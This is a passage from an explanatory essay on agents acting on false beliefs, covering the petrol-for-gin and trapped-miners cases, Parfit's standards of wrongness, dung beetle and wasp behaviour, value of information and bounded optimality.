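Both theorems concern information that the agent's policy contains. A huge lookup table with the right entry for every intervention or goal would satisfy them without doing anything that resembles planning. The sequel also assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. It leaves open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state.

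They describe a variation that covers false beliefs. It assumes only that the agent does well according to its own world-model, not that it also does well in the real world. The same method then recovers that model with the same accuracy, whether or not the model is true.

### How far a false world-model can carry an agent

An agent with badly wrong probabilities can still get a single choice right. But Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent that plans perfectly on a seriously wrong causal model must have substantial regret under at least one local intervention. The theorem doesn't establish how many interventions would expose the error, or whether any of them will happen. The doctor who thinks the response rates are equal could work for decades in a hospital where 70% of patients have disease 1 and never prescribe the wrong treatment.

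Two false beliefs can also cancel each other out and lead to the right action. For example, a householder in a cold room might believe that her heater is a cooler and that setting its switch to "off" turns it on. She wants the supposed cooler stopped, so she sets the switch to "on", and the room warms up. Then somebody installs a new heater and correctly tells her what it is. She wants this one running, but she still believes the switch is reversed, so she sets it to "off" and stays cold. Her case is outside the theorem's strict assumptions, since the switch affects the room, but it illustrates why the theorem needs interventions on each variable separately.

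Giving an agent new goals is a weaker test of its causal knowledge than putting it in new environments. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue every goal optimally in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent that thinks smoke causes fire could therefore do well at any task in an ordinary house, as long as it knew the probabilities of its own actions' outcomes. If somebody brought in a smoke machine, it would wrongly expect the smoke to start a fire.

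For rare events, the error can be even larger relative to the true probability. Suppose an action has a true probability of 0.001 of leading to a disaster. For an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.0067, more than six times that probability. The agent could think the disaster impossible, or several times more likely than it is, and still meet the required standard on every goal.

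## Petrol taken for gin, and the trapped miners: acting rationally on a false belief

A man who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol from a bottle that he believes contains gin, and drinks it. Bernard Williams used this case in *Internal and external reasons* to work out what it takes for someone to have a reason to do something. He found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But he also saw why we might say that the man has a reason, since his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain why he drinks, exactly as they would if the bottle held gin.

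Williams argues that the man who takes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. On his account, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. This rules out the drinker's desire however we describe it. If he wants "the stuff in this bottle", he wants it only because he is wrong about what it is. If he wants gin, drinking this won't get him any. Williams nevertheless adds that a man who drinks it is acting rationally "relative to his false belief".

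The expected-utility rule gives the same result. Suppose a gin and tonic has a utility of 1 for the man, a glass of petrol −500, and going without a drink 0. If he is 99.99% sure that the bottle holds gin, the expected utility of drinking is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 500, or about 0.95. This is more than 0, so he drinks, but he gets −500 because the bottle holds petrol.

The drinker seems to have gone wrong in a way that the pedestrian crushed by a falling cargo door did not, because he could easily have found out the truth by smelling the petrol. Russell and Norvig argue that it makes no sense to blame an agent for ignoring what its senses could never have told it, which excuses the pedestrian but not the drinker. This is a clearer difference than the one between bad luck and error. The pedestrian was right about the odds and had bad luck, while the drinker was wrong about what was in front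 of him and would swallow petrol every time he poured from that bottle. But the pedestrian was also almost certain of something false, that nothing was about to fall on him, and if one gin bottle in 10,000 holds petrol, the drinker was also right about the odds for gin bottles in general.

### Three standards for the same act

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave separate names to the different ways an act can be wrong when the agent is ignorant or mistaken. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true. For the evidence-relative sense, we suppose instead that we hold the beliefs which the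 available evidence decisively supports, and that they are true. An act is wrong in this sense if it would then be wrong in the ordinary sense.

The article gives the example of someone who takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. This saves the baby's life, but given what he believed, he did something nasty.

These definitions need some adjustment for agents that hold beliefs by degrees. A person who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads has no belief about the result that we could imagine to be true. For an agent with a utility function, the three standards become:

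- belief-relative: choose the act with the highest expected utility by the agent's own probabilities;
- evidence-relative: choose the act with the highest expected utility by the probabilities that its evidence supports;
- fact-relative: choose the act with the highest utility in the state that actually holds.

The fact-relative standard is stricter than regret, which compares true expected utilities. The pedestrian's regret was zero, but by the fact-relative standard he should have stayed on the pavement.

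A different act can be best by each standard. Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be best, and the evidence available to her indicates C. If she threw a cloth over the drugs, reached underneath and happened to pull out A, she would be doing what was in fact best, but carelessly.

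The drinker's act was right given his beliefs but wrong given the facts. Whether it was right given his evidence depends on details that Williams leaves out. A sealed bottle with a gin label, bought in a shop, would be strong evidence of gin, but a man who felt just as sure about an unlabelled bottle from a garage shelf would be more confident than his evidence justified.

The Philosophers' Magazine article suggests that we may need only one sense of "wrong", not three, because we can ask what would be wrong given the facts, the agent's beliefs or the evidence. But it then raises a problem with the phrase "given only". What a woman ought to do after making a promise depends partly on whether she made it freely or under duress. We therefore can't ask what she ought to do given only that she made the promise, because we can't describe a world that contains the promise and no other relevant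 fact.

Decision theory can avoid this difficulty. An agent that knows about the promise but not about the duress can assign a probability to duress and average over the cases with and without it, so it doesn't have to imagine a world in which the question has no answer.

### Ten miners and two shafts

A second case separates the standards more sharply, without requiring anyone to hold a false belief. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it from Parfit, who credited it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten survive. If they block the other, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the miner lowest in the shaft drowns.

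Let utility be the number of survivors:

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected at 50% for A | Expected at 95% for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, the rescuers should block neither. They know that this is not in fact the best act, because blocking the right shaft would save everybody, but they can't tell which shaft that is.

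The miners case is a counterexample to some rules that sound like maximising expected utility, such as choosing whatever is probably the best option. Blocking neither shaft has no chance of being the best option, so this rule always excludes it. If there is a 60% chance that the miners are in shaft A, following the rule means blocking A, which saves six miners on average instead of nine. *Living with Uncertainty* uses this rule in its first formulation of the view that what we ought to do depends on our evidence, though it warns that the wording is extremely rough. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is Moral Obligation Objective or Subjective?*, had already defended a refined version of the view based on expected value, which avoids this problem.

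With these utilities, blocking A becomes the best choice once its probability exceeds 90%, since 10 times the probability is then more than 9. The threshold changes with the utilities. A rescuer with a particular horror of losing everyone might value nine survivors at 9.8, on a scale where none is 0 and ten is 10, and would then have to be 98% sure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions philosophers who would rather block one of the shafts because they think it wrong to sacrifice the shortest miner. The rule can accommodate them too, because it takes the agent's values as given. Whether those values are reasonable is a separate question.

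A rescuer might instead be 95% sure the miners are in shaft A. She blocks A, which, given her beliefs, saves 9.5 miners on average, compared with 9 for leaving both shafts open. But the miners are in shaft B, and all ten drown.

Suppose first that her evidence supported the 95%, because a shift register that is right on 95 days out of 100 listed the miners in A. Then she chose well by her beliefs and by her evidence, and her regret is zero. Over 100 such accidents, her policy would save 950 people, while leaving both shafts open would save 900. Her policy would also kill everybody in five of the accidents, and this was one of those five.

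Suppose instead that she had no register, only a hunch, and that her evidence supported no more than 50/50. Blocking A is still the rational choice given her beliefs. She should have blocked neither shaft given her evidence, and if 50/50 is also the true frequency, blocking A saves four fewer lives on average. She should have blocked B given the facts. Each of the three available acts is therefore right by a different standard, as with Jill's three drugs. If the miners had been in A, acting on her hunch would have saved all ten, and blocking A would have been right given the facts but still wrong given her evidence.

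*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates the question of how to act given one's beliefs from the question of what to believe. The rescuer with the hunch answers the first well and the second badly. We can call her irrational overall, as long as we place the fault in her 95% confidence and not in how she acted on it. Someone who was 95% sure the miners were in shaft A but blocked shaft B would have made a different kind of mistake, which better evidence would not have corrected.

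### Which standard the textbook applies

Russell and Norvig give a practical reason for not holding agents to the fact-relative standard. Nobody could design an agent that always does what is actually right unless it could foresee how its actions would turn out.

Their own definition is closest to the evidence-relative standard, because it depends on what the agent should expect given the evidence of its percepts and any built-in knowledge. By that definition, the rescuer with the hunch acts irrationally, because nothing she has sensed or knows supports 95%. But she acts rationally by the expected-utility rule as decision theorists state it, since the rule applies to whatever probabilities she has.

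The words "built-in knowledge" raise a further difficulty. Imagine a rescue robot built with a 95% probability for shaft A, because the crew was nearly always there in the mine where its makers tested it. It now works in another mine, where the crew divides its time equally between the shafts, and it has sensed nothing about where the crew is. In ordinary English, you can't know something that is false. If we read the definition strictly, the 95% is therefore not knowledge and the robot may not rely on it, but the definition doesn't supply another figure. The robot has no percepts about the miners, so it has no evidence for 50/50 either.

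If we read "knowledge" loosely, as the textbook does in discussing incorrect prior knowledge, the robot may start from 95%. Blocking shaft A is then rational, even though it saves five miners on average when the robot could have saved nine. On this reading, the definition is belief-relative about the agent's starting point and evidence-relative about what it learns afterwards. The loose reading is probably the only workable one for machines, since every machine has to start from something, but the wording of the definition doesn't settle which reading is correct.

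### Sniffing the bottle

Before he pours, the drinker has another option, which is to smell what is in the bottle. Say that this costs him 0.1 in trouble and embarrassment, and that it always reveals petrol. Write p for the probability that he gives to petrol. If he drinks without sniffing, his expected utility is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 500 = 1 − 501p

If he sniffs first, he drinks when it is gin and goes without when it is petrol, so his expected utility is

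(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 − p

The second figure is larger when 500p is more than 0.1. Sniffing is therefore better than drinking straight away when p, the chance of petrol, is above 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

| His probability of petrol | Drink at once | Sniff first | Go without | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | drink |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | sniff |
| 10% | −49.1 | 0.80 | 0 | sniff |
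| 95% | −474.95 | −0.05 | 0 | go without |

If he is more than 90% sure that the drink is petrol, checking isn't worth the trouble. If he has a cold and would notice petrol only half the time, a sniff prevents half as much harm, so the lower threshold doubles to 0.04%.

The statistician I. J. Good published the general result behind this calculation in 1967. If information is free, an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing. This is because, whatever the agent learns, it can still take the act it would have taken in ignorance, and doing so every time has the same expected utility as not looking. Choosing the best act after each possible observation can only match or improve on that. Looking has a positive value if some possible observation would change the choice for the better. The agent should pay for the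 information if this value exceeds the price.

Good's result concerns what the agent expects by its own probabilities. A drinker who puts petrol at 0.01% values a sniff at 0.05, half of what it costs, so he doesn't bother. In fact it would have saved him 500. The belief that made drinking look safe also made checking look pointless, as with the vacuum robot that declined to pay for a camera. (If he gave petrol a probability of exactly zero, he would not pay anything for a sniff.)

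He was right not to sniff, then, given his beliefs. Whether he was also right given his evidence depends again on how likely the bottle was to hold petrol. If one bottle in a million does, nobody needs to smell their gin. If the bottle came from a garage shelf where one in 100 does, he should have sniffed it given his evidence, whatever he believed.

It is also unclear what his evidence includes. The Philosophers' Magazine article lists "the evidence available" and "the evidence available to her" as different things we might hold fixed when judging an act. If the smell counts as available before he leans over the bottle, the evidence was against drinking all along. If it doesn't, the evidence may have favoured gin, and the only open question is whether he should have gathered more. The second view is easier to apply because it treats sniffing as another act with benefits and drawbacks, just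 as the textbook treats looking before crossing a road, and nobody has to decide how close he must be to the bottle before the smell counts as his evidence.

### Whether we ought to do what is in fact best

So far "should" has been relative to a standard. Many moral philosophers think that one of these standards determines what we really ought to do, and some think it is the one based on the facts. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, gives a qualified defence of this view, which is called objectivism. His central case has the same structure as the drinker's. Gomez is looking for her wallet in the dark. Chen is by the light switch, and all her beliefs and evidence indicate that flipping it will turn on the light. In fact it will set off a bomb and kill 20 innocent people.

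Most people feel that Chen does nothing wrong by flipping the switch. Graham answers that she acts wrongly but blamelessly, like a person who takes someone else's identical jacket from a cloakroom. He even thinks she would deserve blame for not flipping it, because as far as she can tell she would be refusing to help Gomez for no reason. Objectivists can therefore agree with everyone else about how to treat Chen and still call her act wrong.

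A common complaint is that objectivism is useless to anyone who has to decide without knowing the facts. G. E. Moore, an earlier objectivist, thought we may be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it is probably the best act, even when it turns out not to be. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this doesn't help the rescuers, who know that leaving both shafts open is not the best act. They also doubt that Moore's answer works in other cases. A driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road may be nearly certain that no car is coming, and therefore that speeding through would be best. She still shouldn't speed. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, the same odds might well justify speeding. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so she can't decide from the ranking alone. She also needs to know how much worse a collision is, a point that Kolodny and MacFarlane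 credit to the philosopher Allan Gibbard.

Graham has a better answer than Moore's. Suppose a selfish person comes to accept hedonism, the theory that how well off we are depends only on our pleasures and pains. Hedonism doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs, but she can still use it under uncertainty by working out how well off she would be in each possible outcome and applying a reasonable decision theory to the results. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person can't do the same with an objective moral theory. If critics object that the moral theory then needs help from a decision theory, he replies that every moral theory needs help from ordinary deductive reasoning.

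In expected-utility notation, u(a, z) is the value that the moral theory assigns to act a in state z, and the probabilities come from the agent's beliefs. If value is measured in survivors, maximizing expected value in the miners case means leaving both shafts open. An objectivist who follows this method acts as everybody else would, but must judge the act wrong.

Frank Jackson's reply to objectivism relies on this. *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (Spelman 2017) presents his case, in which Jill again has three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve her patient's skin complaint without curing it completely. One of B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Clearly she should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two would be better.

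Jackson's case challenges objectivism more than an ordinary gamble does, as a review of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains. An objectivist doctor who withholds a risky drug that might be the best treatment thinks she doesn't know what she ought to do, so she plays safe without choosing anything she believes to be wrong. But if Jill is an objectivist, she knows that prescribing A is wrong and has to prescribe it anyway. Zimmerman holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong overall. Since a conscientious Jill would prescribe A, he concludes that prescribing A can't be wrong, and that objectivism is false.

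That argument depends on whether a conscientious person can knowingly do wrong. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* argues that she can, when her uncertainty is about morality itself. Suppose she is torn between two moral theories. The first approves of act X and condemns act Y as monstrous, the second does the reverse, and both regard a third act, Z, as a minor wrong. She can be certain that Z is wrong and still sensibly choose it. If so, Jill's case doesn't refute objectivism, because Jill too may be choosing a small wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one.

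According to Spelman, Graham's reply to Jackson also grants that Jill should prescribe drug A, but takes this to be a pragmatic "should" from which nothing follows about her moral obligations. Spelman finds that implausible and proposes a test. Suppose Jill prescribes A and later learns that B was the cure. She might well say "I should have prescribed B", but she would hardly say that she had violated a moral obligation. This is some evidence about how people use the phrase, though an objectivist who already believes in blameless wrongdoing may not be moved by people's reluctance to say that Jill did wrong.

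Spelman holds that our moral obligations depend on our beliefs. A notorious implication is that if Hitler believed it was best for him to command genocide, then commanding it was morally permissible. Spelman accepts this implication but denies that it is a good reason to reject the view. The expected-utility rule does not have this implication, because to call a choice rational relative to someone's beliefs and aims is not to call it morally permissible.

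Graham and Zimmerman both refuse to settle the dispute by giving each side its own "ought", and for the same reason, although they disagree about nearly everything else. Zimmerman imagines advising the first Jill, whose facts, beliefs and evidence favour different drugs. You tell her that she ought objectively to prescribe A, subjectively B, and prospectively (that is, given her evidence) C. She would still have to ask which of these "oughts" she ought to act on.

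Kolodny and MacFarlane reach the same conclusion by thinking about advice. The rescuer says, "I ought to leave both shafts open." Someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block A." If she means "by my information" and he means "by the facts", they aren't disagreeing, and his "no" makes no sense. These two meanings also don't cover every case. Suppose the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will move. He knows that blocking A will save nine for certain, and that each of the other two options will save either all ten or none. He would also say, "No, you ought to block A." But leaving both shafts open is best given her information, and one of the two gambles is best given the facts, so his "ought" fits neither meaning.

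Kolodny and MacFarlane's alternative starts from a puzzle in the miners case. The miners are in either A or B, and we ought to block A if they are in A and B if they are in B. It seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, but we ought to block neither. They accept every premise and give up modus ponens, the rule of logic that lets us infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". They admit that at first glance this seems to sacrifice something more important than what it saves.

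Roughly, they hold that "if the miners are in A" adds a supposition to our information, and that we judge what we ought to do by the enlarged information. The miners' being in A adds nothing to what we know, so we can't infer that we ought to block A. In the same way, we can accept that if the bottle holds petrol, the drinker ought to pour it away. The bottle does hold petrol, but until he finds that out, his own deliberation gives him no reason to pour it away. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that most everyday uses of modus ponens survive, and the miners case suggests that this is because we usually draw the inference once we know that the "if" part is true.

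## The dung beetle: an assumption built in by evolution

Many agents, unlike the man who drank petrol, have no definite belief that they could state and we could correct. Russell and Norvig give the example of a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs, and fetches a ball of dung from a nearby heap to plug the entrance. If somebody takes the ball from it on the way, the beetle walks on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest, "never noticing that it is missing". In their view, evolution has built an assumption into the beetle's behaviour, and the behaviour fails when the assumption doesn't hold.

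The beetle may falsely believe that it is holding a ball, or it may have no belief about the ball, only a routine that usually works. Beetles also may not really behave this way.

### What beetles do without the ball

Russell and Norvig's passage cites no source for the story, and well-studied species behave differently. *The Sacred Beetle, and Others* draws on about forty years that Fabre spent watching dung beetles in the south of France. The sacred beetle lays its egg in a cavity inside a specially made ball, and the larva eats the walls. The balls it rolls across open ground are food for the adult, and other beetles constantly try to steal them. A robbed beetle fights for its ball, and after two or three failed attempts to get it back, it returns to the dung heap and makes another.

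The South African beetle *Scarabaeus galenus* is closer to the textbook's description because it digs its burrow before fetching dung. It carries pellets home between its hind legs and drops them down the burrow as a food store. In *A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks*, Dacke, el Jundi and colleagues (2020) report that the beetle is rarely seen coming home without a pellet, but they didn't try taking the pellet away.

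Baird, Byrne and colleagues (2012), in *The Dung Beetle Dance*, studied a ball-rolling species, *Scarabaeus nigroaeneus*. When this beetle loses its ball or loses control of it, it often climbs on top of the ball and turns around to take a bearing, which the researchers call a dance. All 22 beetles that rolled into a closed door at the end of a tunnel danced within seconds, then rolled straight into the door again. So this beetle does register that something has gone wrong, but its response is sometimes useless.

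One of the thousands of dung beetle species may do exactly what the textbook describes, but the story is safer to treat as a thought experiment than as a fact about dung beetles in general.

### The wasp that repeats itself

Writers on the mind often tell a similar story about *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in alone, apparently to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She supposedly does this every time, up to forty times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine, and Daniel Dennett used the story for decades.

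Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it to a popular book on the brain that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963. Wooldridge had probably taken it from an encyclopaedic work of 1931, which went on to describe an American *Sphex* that did learn to drag her prey straight in. Wooldridge left that out. The original observer was Fabre, whose own results were mixed. Later naturalists, among them George and Elizabeth Peckham, G. P. Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, tried the same test on various digger wasps. Keijzer's review gives these results:

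| Observer | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | one colony of *Sphex* | about 40 repeats by one wasp, until Fabre gave up |
| Fabre | another colony of the same species | prey dragged straight in, often after two or three repeats |
| The Peckhams | one American *Sphex* | prey dragged straight in after at most seven repeats |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 repeats, then straight in |
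| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 dragged the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Repeating the visit may also be useful. Some wasps turn around inside the burrow so that they can pull the prey in, and a wasp that skipped the visit would need another way to turn. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Caterpillars also slide away naturally on sandy slopes. One of Teschner's wasps lost hers this way six times. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

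Keijzer concludes that wasps show both fixed and flexible behaviour. He suspects the story remains popular partly because we stop seeing the wasp as an agent once an experimenter seems to control it completely. The wasp is an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense either way.

### Whether the beetle has a false belief

Suppose the textbook's beetle exists. Picking up a ball might switch on an internal state that dropping the ball normally switches off, but that stays on when the experimenter removes the ball with tweezers. Or the beetle might run through a fixed series of movements once it leaves the heap, and nothing inside it depends on whether it still has a ball. Unlike a series of movements, an internal state that normally tracks the ball looks like something that could be true or false.

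The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that we could identify some beliefs by the actions they lead to. We can say that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar is poisonous if bad experiences have taught it not to eat that kind. The belief is true if avoiding those caterpillars is useful, as it is when they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this idea in 1990 as "success semantics". For Whyte, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes together with any desire will fulfil that desire.

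The beetle's plugging movements can succeed only if it has a ball. If an internal state causes those movements, Whyte's success semantics implies that the state is false once somebody has taken the ball. But this assumes the state is a belief. The theory applies to states that combine with various desires to cause various actions, whereas the beetle's state serves only one purpose, which makes its content hard to determine. Plugging also fails if the ball is too small or the nest has collapsed, so the state might mean "I have a ball", "I have a big enough ball" or "everything is ready for plugging". If the same state also led a hungry beetle to stop and eat, we could look for what both actions require, which is dung between its legs.

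The philosopher Robert Brandom objected to success semantics in general because even a true belief doesn't guarantee success. Any number of obstacles can intervene, and the content of every belief can't include the absence of them all. False beliefs can also combine to produce success, as they did for the householder who mistook her heater for a cooler and was also wrong about which way its switch worked. Excluding such cases requires assuming that the agent's other beliefs are true, so the theory seems to rely on the notion of truth it is supposed to explain. A defender can reply that the theory determines the truth conditions of all an agent's beliefs at once. For an insect, we also have to decide what plugging is for before we can say what counts as success.

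Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a behavioural test in 2023, as part of a definition of deception that would apply to AI systems. Write a for what the agent does, a_T for what it would do if it observed that a proposition was true, and a_F for what it would do if it observed that the proposition was false. The agent believes the proposition if

a = a_T and a_T ≠ a_F

The belief is false if the proposition is false.

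For the proposition "I am holding the ball", a = a_T, because after the theft the textbook's beetle does what it would do with a ball. Whether a_T ≠ a_F depends on what counts as observing that the ball has gone. If empty legs count, the beetle has made that observation and carried on anyway, so by Ward's test it has no belief about the ball. If it can't feel the difference, the test gives no clear answer, because we need to know what the beetle would do if it could, and it may have no sense through which anybody could inform it. Under success semantics, by contrast, the beetle has a false belief as long as it has an internal state to assess.

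*Scarabaeus nigroaeneus* rolls its ball away from the heap in a straight line, using the sun as its main compass. Baird and colleagues turned a tunnel through 180 degrees while a beetle was rolling its ball inside. Of 40 beetles, 19 danced, and 18 of those then reversed direction. With other beetles, the researchers left the tunnel alone, shaded the sun, and used a mirror to make it appear on the opposite side of the sky. Of these 32 beetles, 19 danced, and 15 of those turned back. Undisturbed beetles in a straight tunnel rarely danced. The 15 acted as though they had been rotated, so by Ward's test they falsely believed they had been facing the wrong way.

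When the researchers instead covered the tunnel, hiding the sky, and turned it, all 21 beetles kept rolling back the way they had come. This evidence is limited because the test concerns what the same beetle would do after a different observation, and these were different beetles. About half of them also ignored a real turn under an open sky.

*Scarabaeus galenus* can be wrong about where its burrow is. It finds the burrow by path integration, keeping a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled. Dacke and colleagues moved 19 beetles half a metre while they were at the food. The beetles set off parallel to their proper route and began searching roughly where the burrow would have been if it had moved with them. In a further test, three of six beetles ran past their open burrow, even within a few centimetres of it. On both accounts, the beetle has a false belief. Its walk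 would have succeeded if the burrow had been at the end of it, and when the beetle finds no burrow there, it changes its behaviour and starts walking in loops.

Ward's test is lenient in some ways. A thermostat whose sensor has stuck at 15°C runs the heater as though the room were cold, and would stop if it sensed 25°C. By the test, it has a false belief about the temperature, though not about its wiring, because it can't sense its wiring. People who think that believing takes more than this will want a stricter test. In other ways the test is too strict. A beetle that knew the ball had gone, but had no better option than walking home, would act the same whether it sensed the ball or not, so it would count as having no belief about the ball. The test also ignores degrees of belief. Whether the vacuum robot gives room B a 5% or a 19% chance of being dirty, it stays in room A, as it would if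 it saw that B was clean, so in both cases it counts as believing that B is clean.

### Autonomy

Russell and Norvig use the beetle's story to illustrate autonomy, by which they mean the extent to which an agent's own experience determines its behaviour, rather than freedom from human control. An agent lacks autonomy if it acts entirely on built-in knowledge and can ignore its percepts. In that case its designer deserves the credit for its successes, as with the clock whose maker had foreseen a trip to Australia. For an insect, natural selection takes the place of the designer.

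An agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge would have to act at random. Reflexes keep young animals alive long enough to learn, and designers should likewise give a machine some initial knowledge and the ability to learn. A chess program that looks up every move in a table of about 35^100 entries is at the other extreme. It has no autonomy even if every entry is right, and any unexpected change in its environment would make it fail.

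An agent can depend on experience in one respect and not in another. *Scarabaeus galenus* walks home by a route worked out from its outward journey, but this method rests on the assumption that nobody will pick the beetle up. The Peckhams' wasp changed her procedure during each session but needed more repeats on the last day than on the first, so it seems that the lesson didn't last. Baerends found that an *Ammophila* wasp inspects her nest in the morning and, for the rest of that day and even the next, adjusts the number of caterpillars she brings to what she found. This is a good use of experience, but if the nest changes after the inspection, she could act on an outdated count.

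### The best program for a small brain

Checking an assumption takes time and energy, so an agent that never checks can sometimes do better than one that does. Judging when this happens requires a standard that includes such costs. Russell distinguishes several standards, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, set out:

- Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action.
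- Calculative rationality means eventually arriving at what would have been the best action, possibly too late to take it.
- Bounded optimality means doing at least as well, in expectation, as any other agent with the same computing resources.

(Their list also includes Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, which means accepting the first option that is good enough.) Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality as a property of programs. If L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, the boundedly optimal program is

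l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over all l in L_M

V is the expected utility, under the utility function U, of running program l on machine M in the environments E. If we weight those environments by how often they occur, V is a true expected utility. V doesn't depend on the program's beliefs, or on whether it has any, so we can apply this standard to the beetle without deciding what it believes.

Suppose that a sealed nest is worth 100 to a beetle and an open one nothing. Checking for the ball costs 1, because it slows the beetle down. If the ball is missing, fetching another costs 20 and always works. Let p be the proportion of trips on which the ball gets lost. Then the average results are

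never check: 100(1 − p) = 100 − 100p

always check: 100 − 1 − 20p = 99 − 20p

Checking is better when 80p > 1, which means p is above 1.25%. In general, the threshold is what a check uses up divided by what a timely check saves.

At a loss rate of 0.2%, 1,000 beetles that never check leave two nests open and score 99,800 in total. If all 1,000 always check, they seal every nest but lose 1,000 points to the checks and 40 to the two extra trips, for a total of 98,960. If the machine can run only these two programs, never checking is boundedly optimal, even though two of the beetles will still try to plug their nests with a missing ball, as in the textbook's story. At a loss rate of 5%, always checking is better, with an average score of 98 compared with 95 for never checking.

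The calculation is like the drinker's when deciding whether to sniff the bottle, except that p is the actual loss rate, which the beetle doesn't have to estimate.

A slightly better machine would allow a third program. Suppose the beetle can feel a jolt, which accompanies 90% of losses and also occurs on 2% of safe trips, and that it checks only after a jolt. It then averages 99.98 − 28.88p:

| Loss rate | Never check | Check after a jolt | Always check |
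|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99 | 99.98 | 99.00 |
| 0.2% | 99.80 | 99.92 | 98.96 |
| 5% | 95.00 | 98.54 | 98.00 |
| 30% | 70.00 | 91.32 | 93.00 |

Never checking is now best only if the beetle loses less than about 0.03% of its balls, and always checking is best only if it loses more than about 11%. The same routine can therefore be best for one animal and poor for another that has better senses or lives among more thieves. Fabre's sacred beetles, which faced constant theft, did notice when they lost a ball.

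*Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, makes a similar point about thinking. Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right, or first calculate which turn has the higher expected utility. If calculating itself lowers the agent's utility, one of the two turns will generally have a higher expected utility than stopping to calculate, because the calculation only leads to a turn the agent could have taken anyway. An instinct, or a habit like brushing one's teeth, may therefore be an efficient way to maximise expected utility. The chapter also describes AI systems that adjust how precisely they calculate, putting in more effort when more is at stake.

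Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think bounded optimality is arguably the best of Russell's standards, but note that it is often hard to achieve. Because of this difficulty, Russell and Subramanian, with Ronald Parr, defined a weaker version called asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

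Bounded optimality also depends on which environments we include in E. An experimenter who takes the ball on every trip raises the loss rate to 100%, so beetles that never check score nothing. We learn little from this about how well the routine works where beetles normally live. But natural environments can change too. If new thieves raised the loss rate from 0.2% to 5%, beetles that never check would score an average of 3 less per nest than beetles that always check. This shortfall would last until natural selection changed the routine, unless the beetles could learn from their losses.

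## A learner whose starting assumptions exclude the truth

Natural selection may take many generations to correct an assumption built into a beetle. An agent that learns from its own experience often corrects its false beliefs sooner, but only if its starting assumptions don't rule out the truth, and sometimes only if it also acts in ways that would reveal the truth.

The standard account of learning from evidence is Bayes's rule. An agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis it considers. After an observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two hypotheses, H and K, the rescaling cancels out:

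odds of H against K after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under H ÷ probability of the data under K)

Suppose a learner is sure that a coin lands heads either 40% or 80% of the time, and starts with even odds between the two. A head is twice as likely if the rate is 80%, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 80%. A tail is a third as likely (20% instead of 60%), so each tail divides those odds by 3. If the true rate is 80% and 100 tosses give 80 heads, the odds reach about 350 trillion to 1 in favour of 80%.

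### When learning leads to the truth

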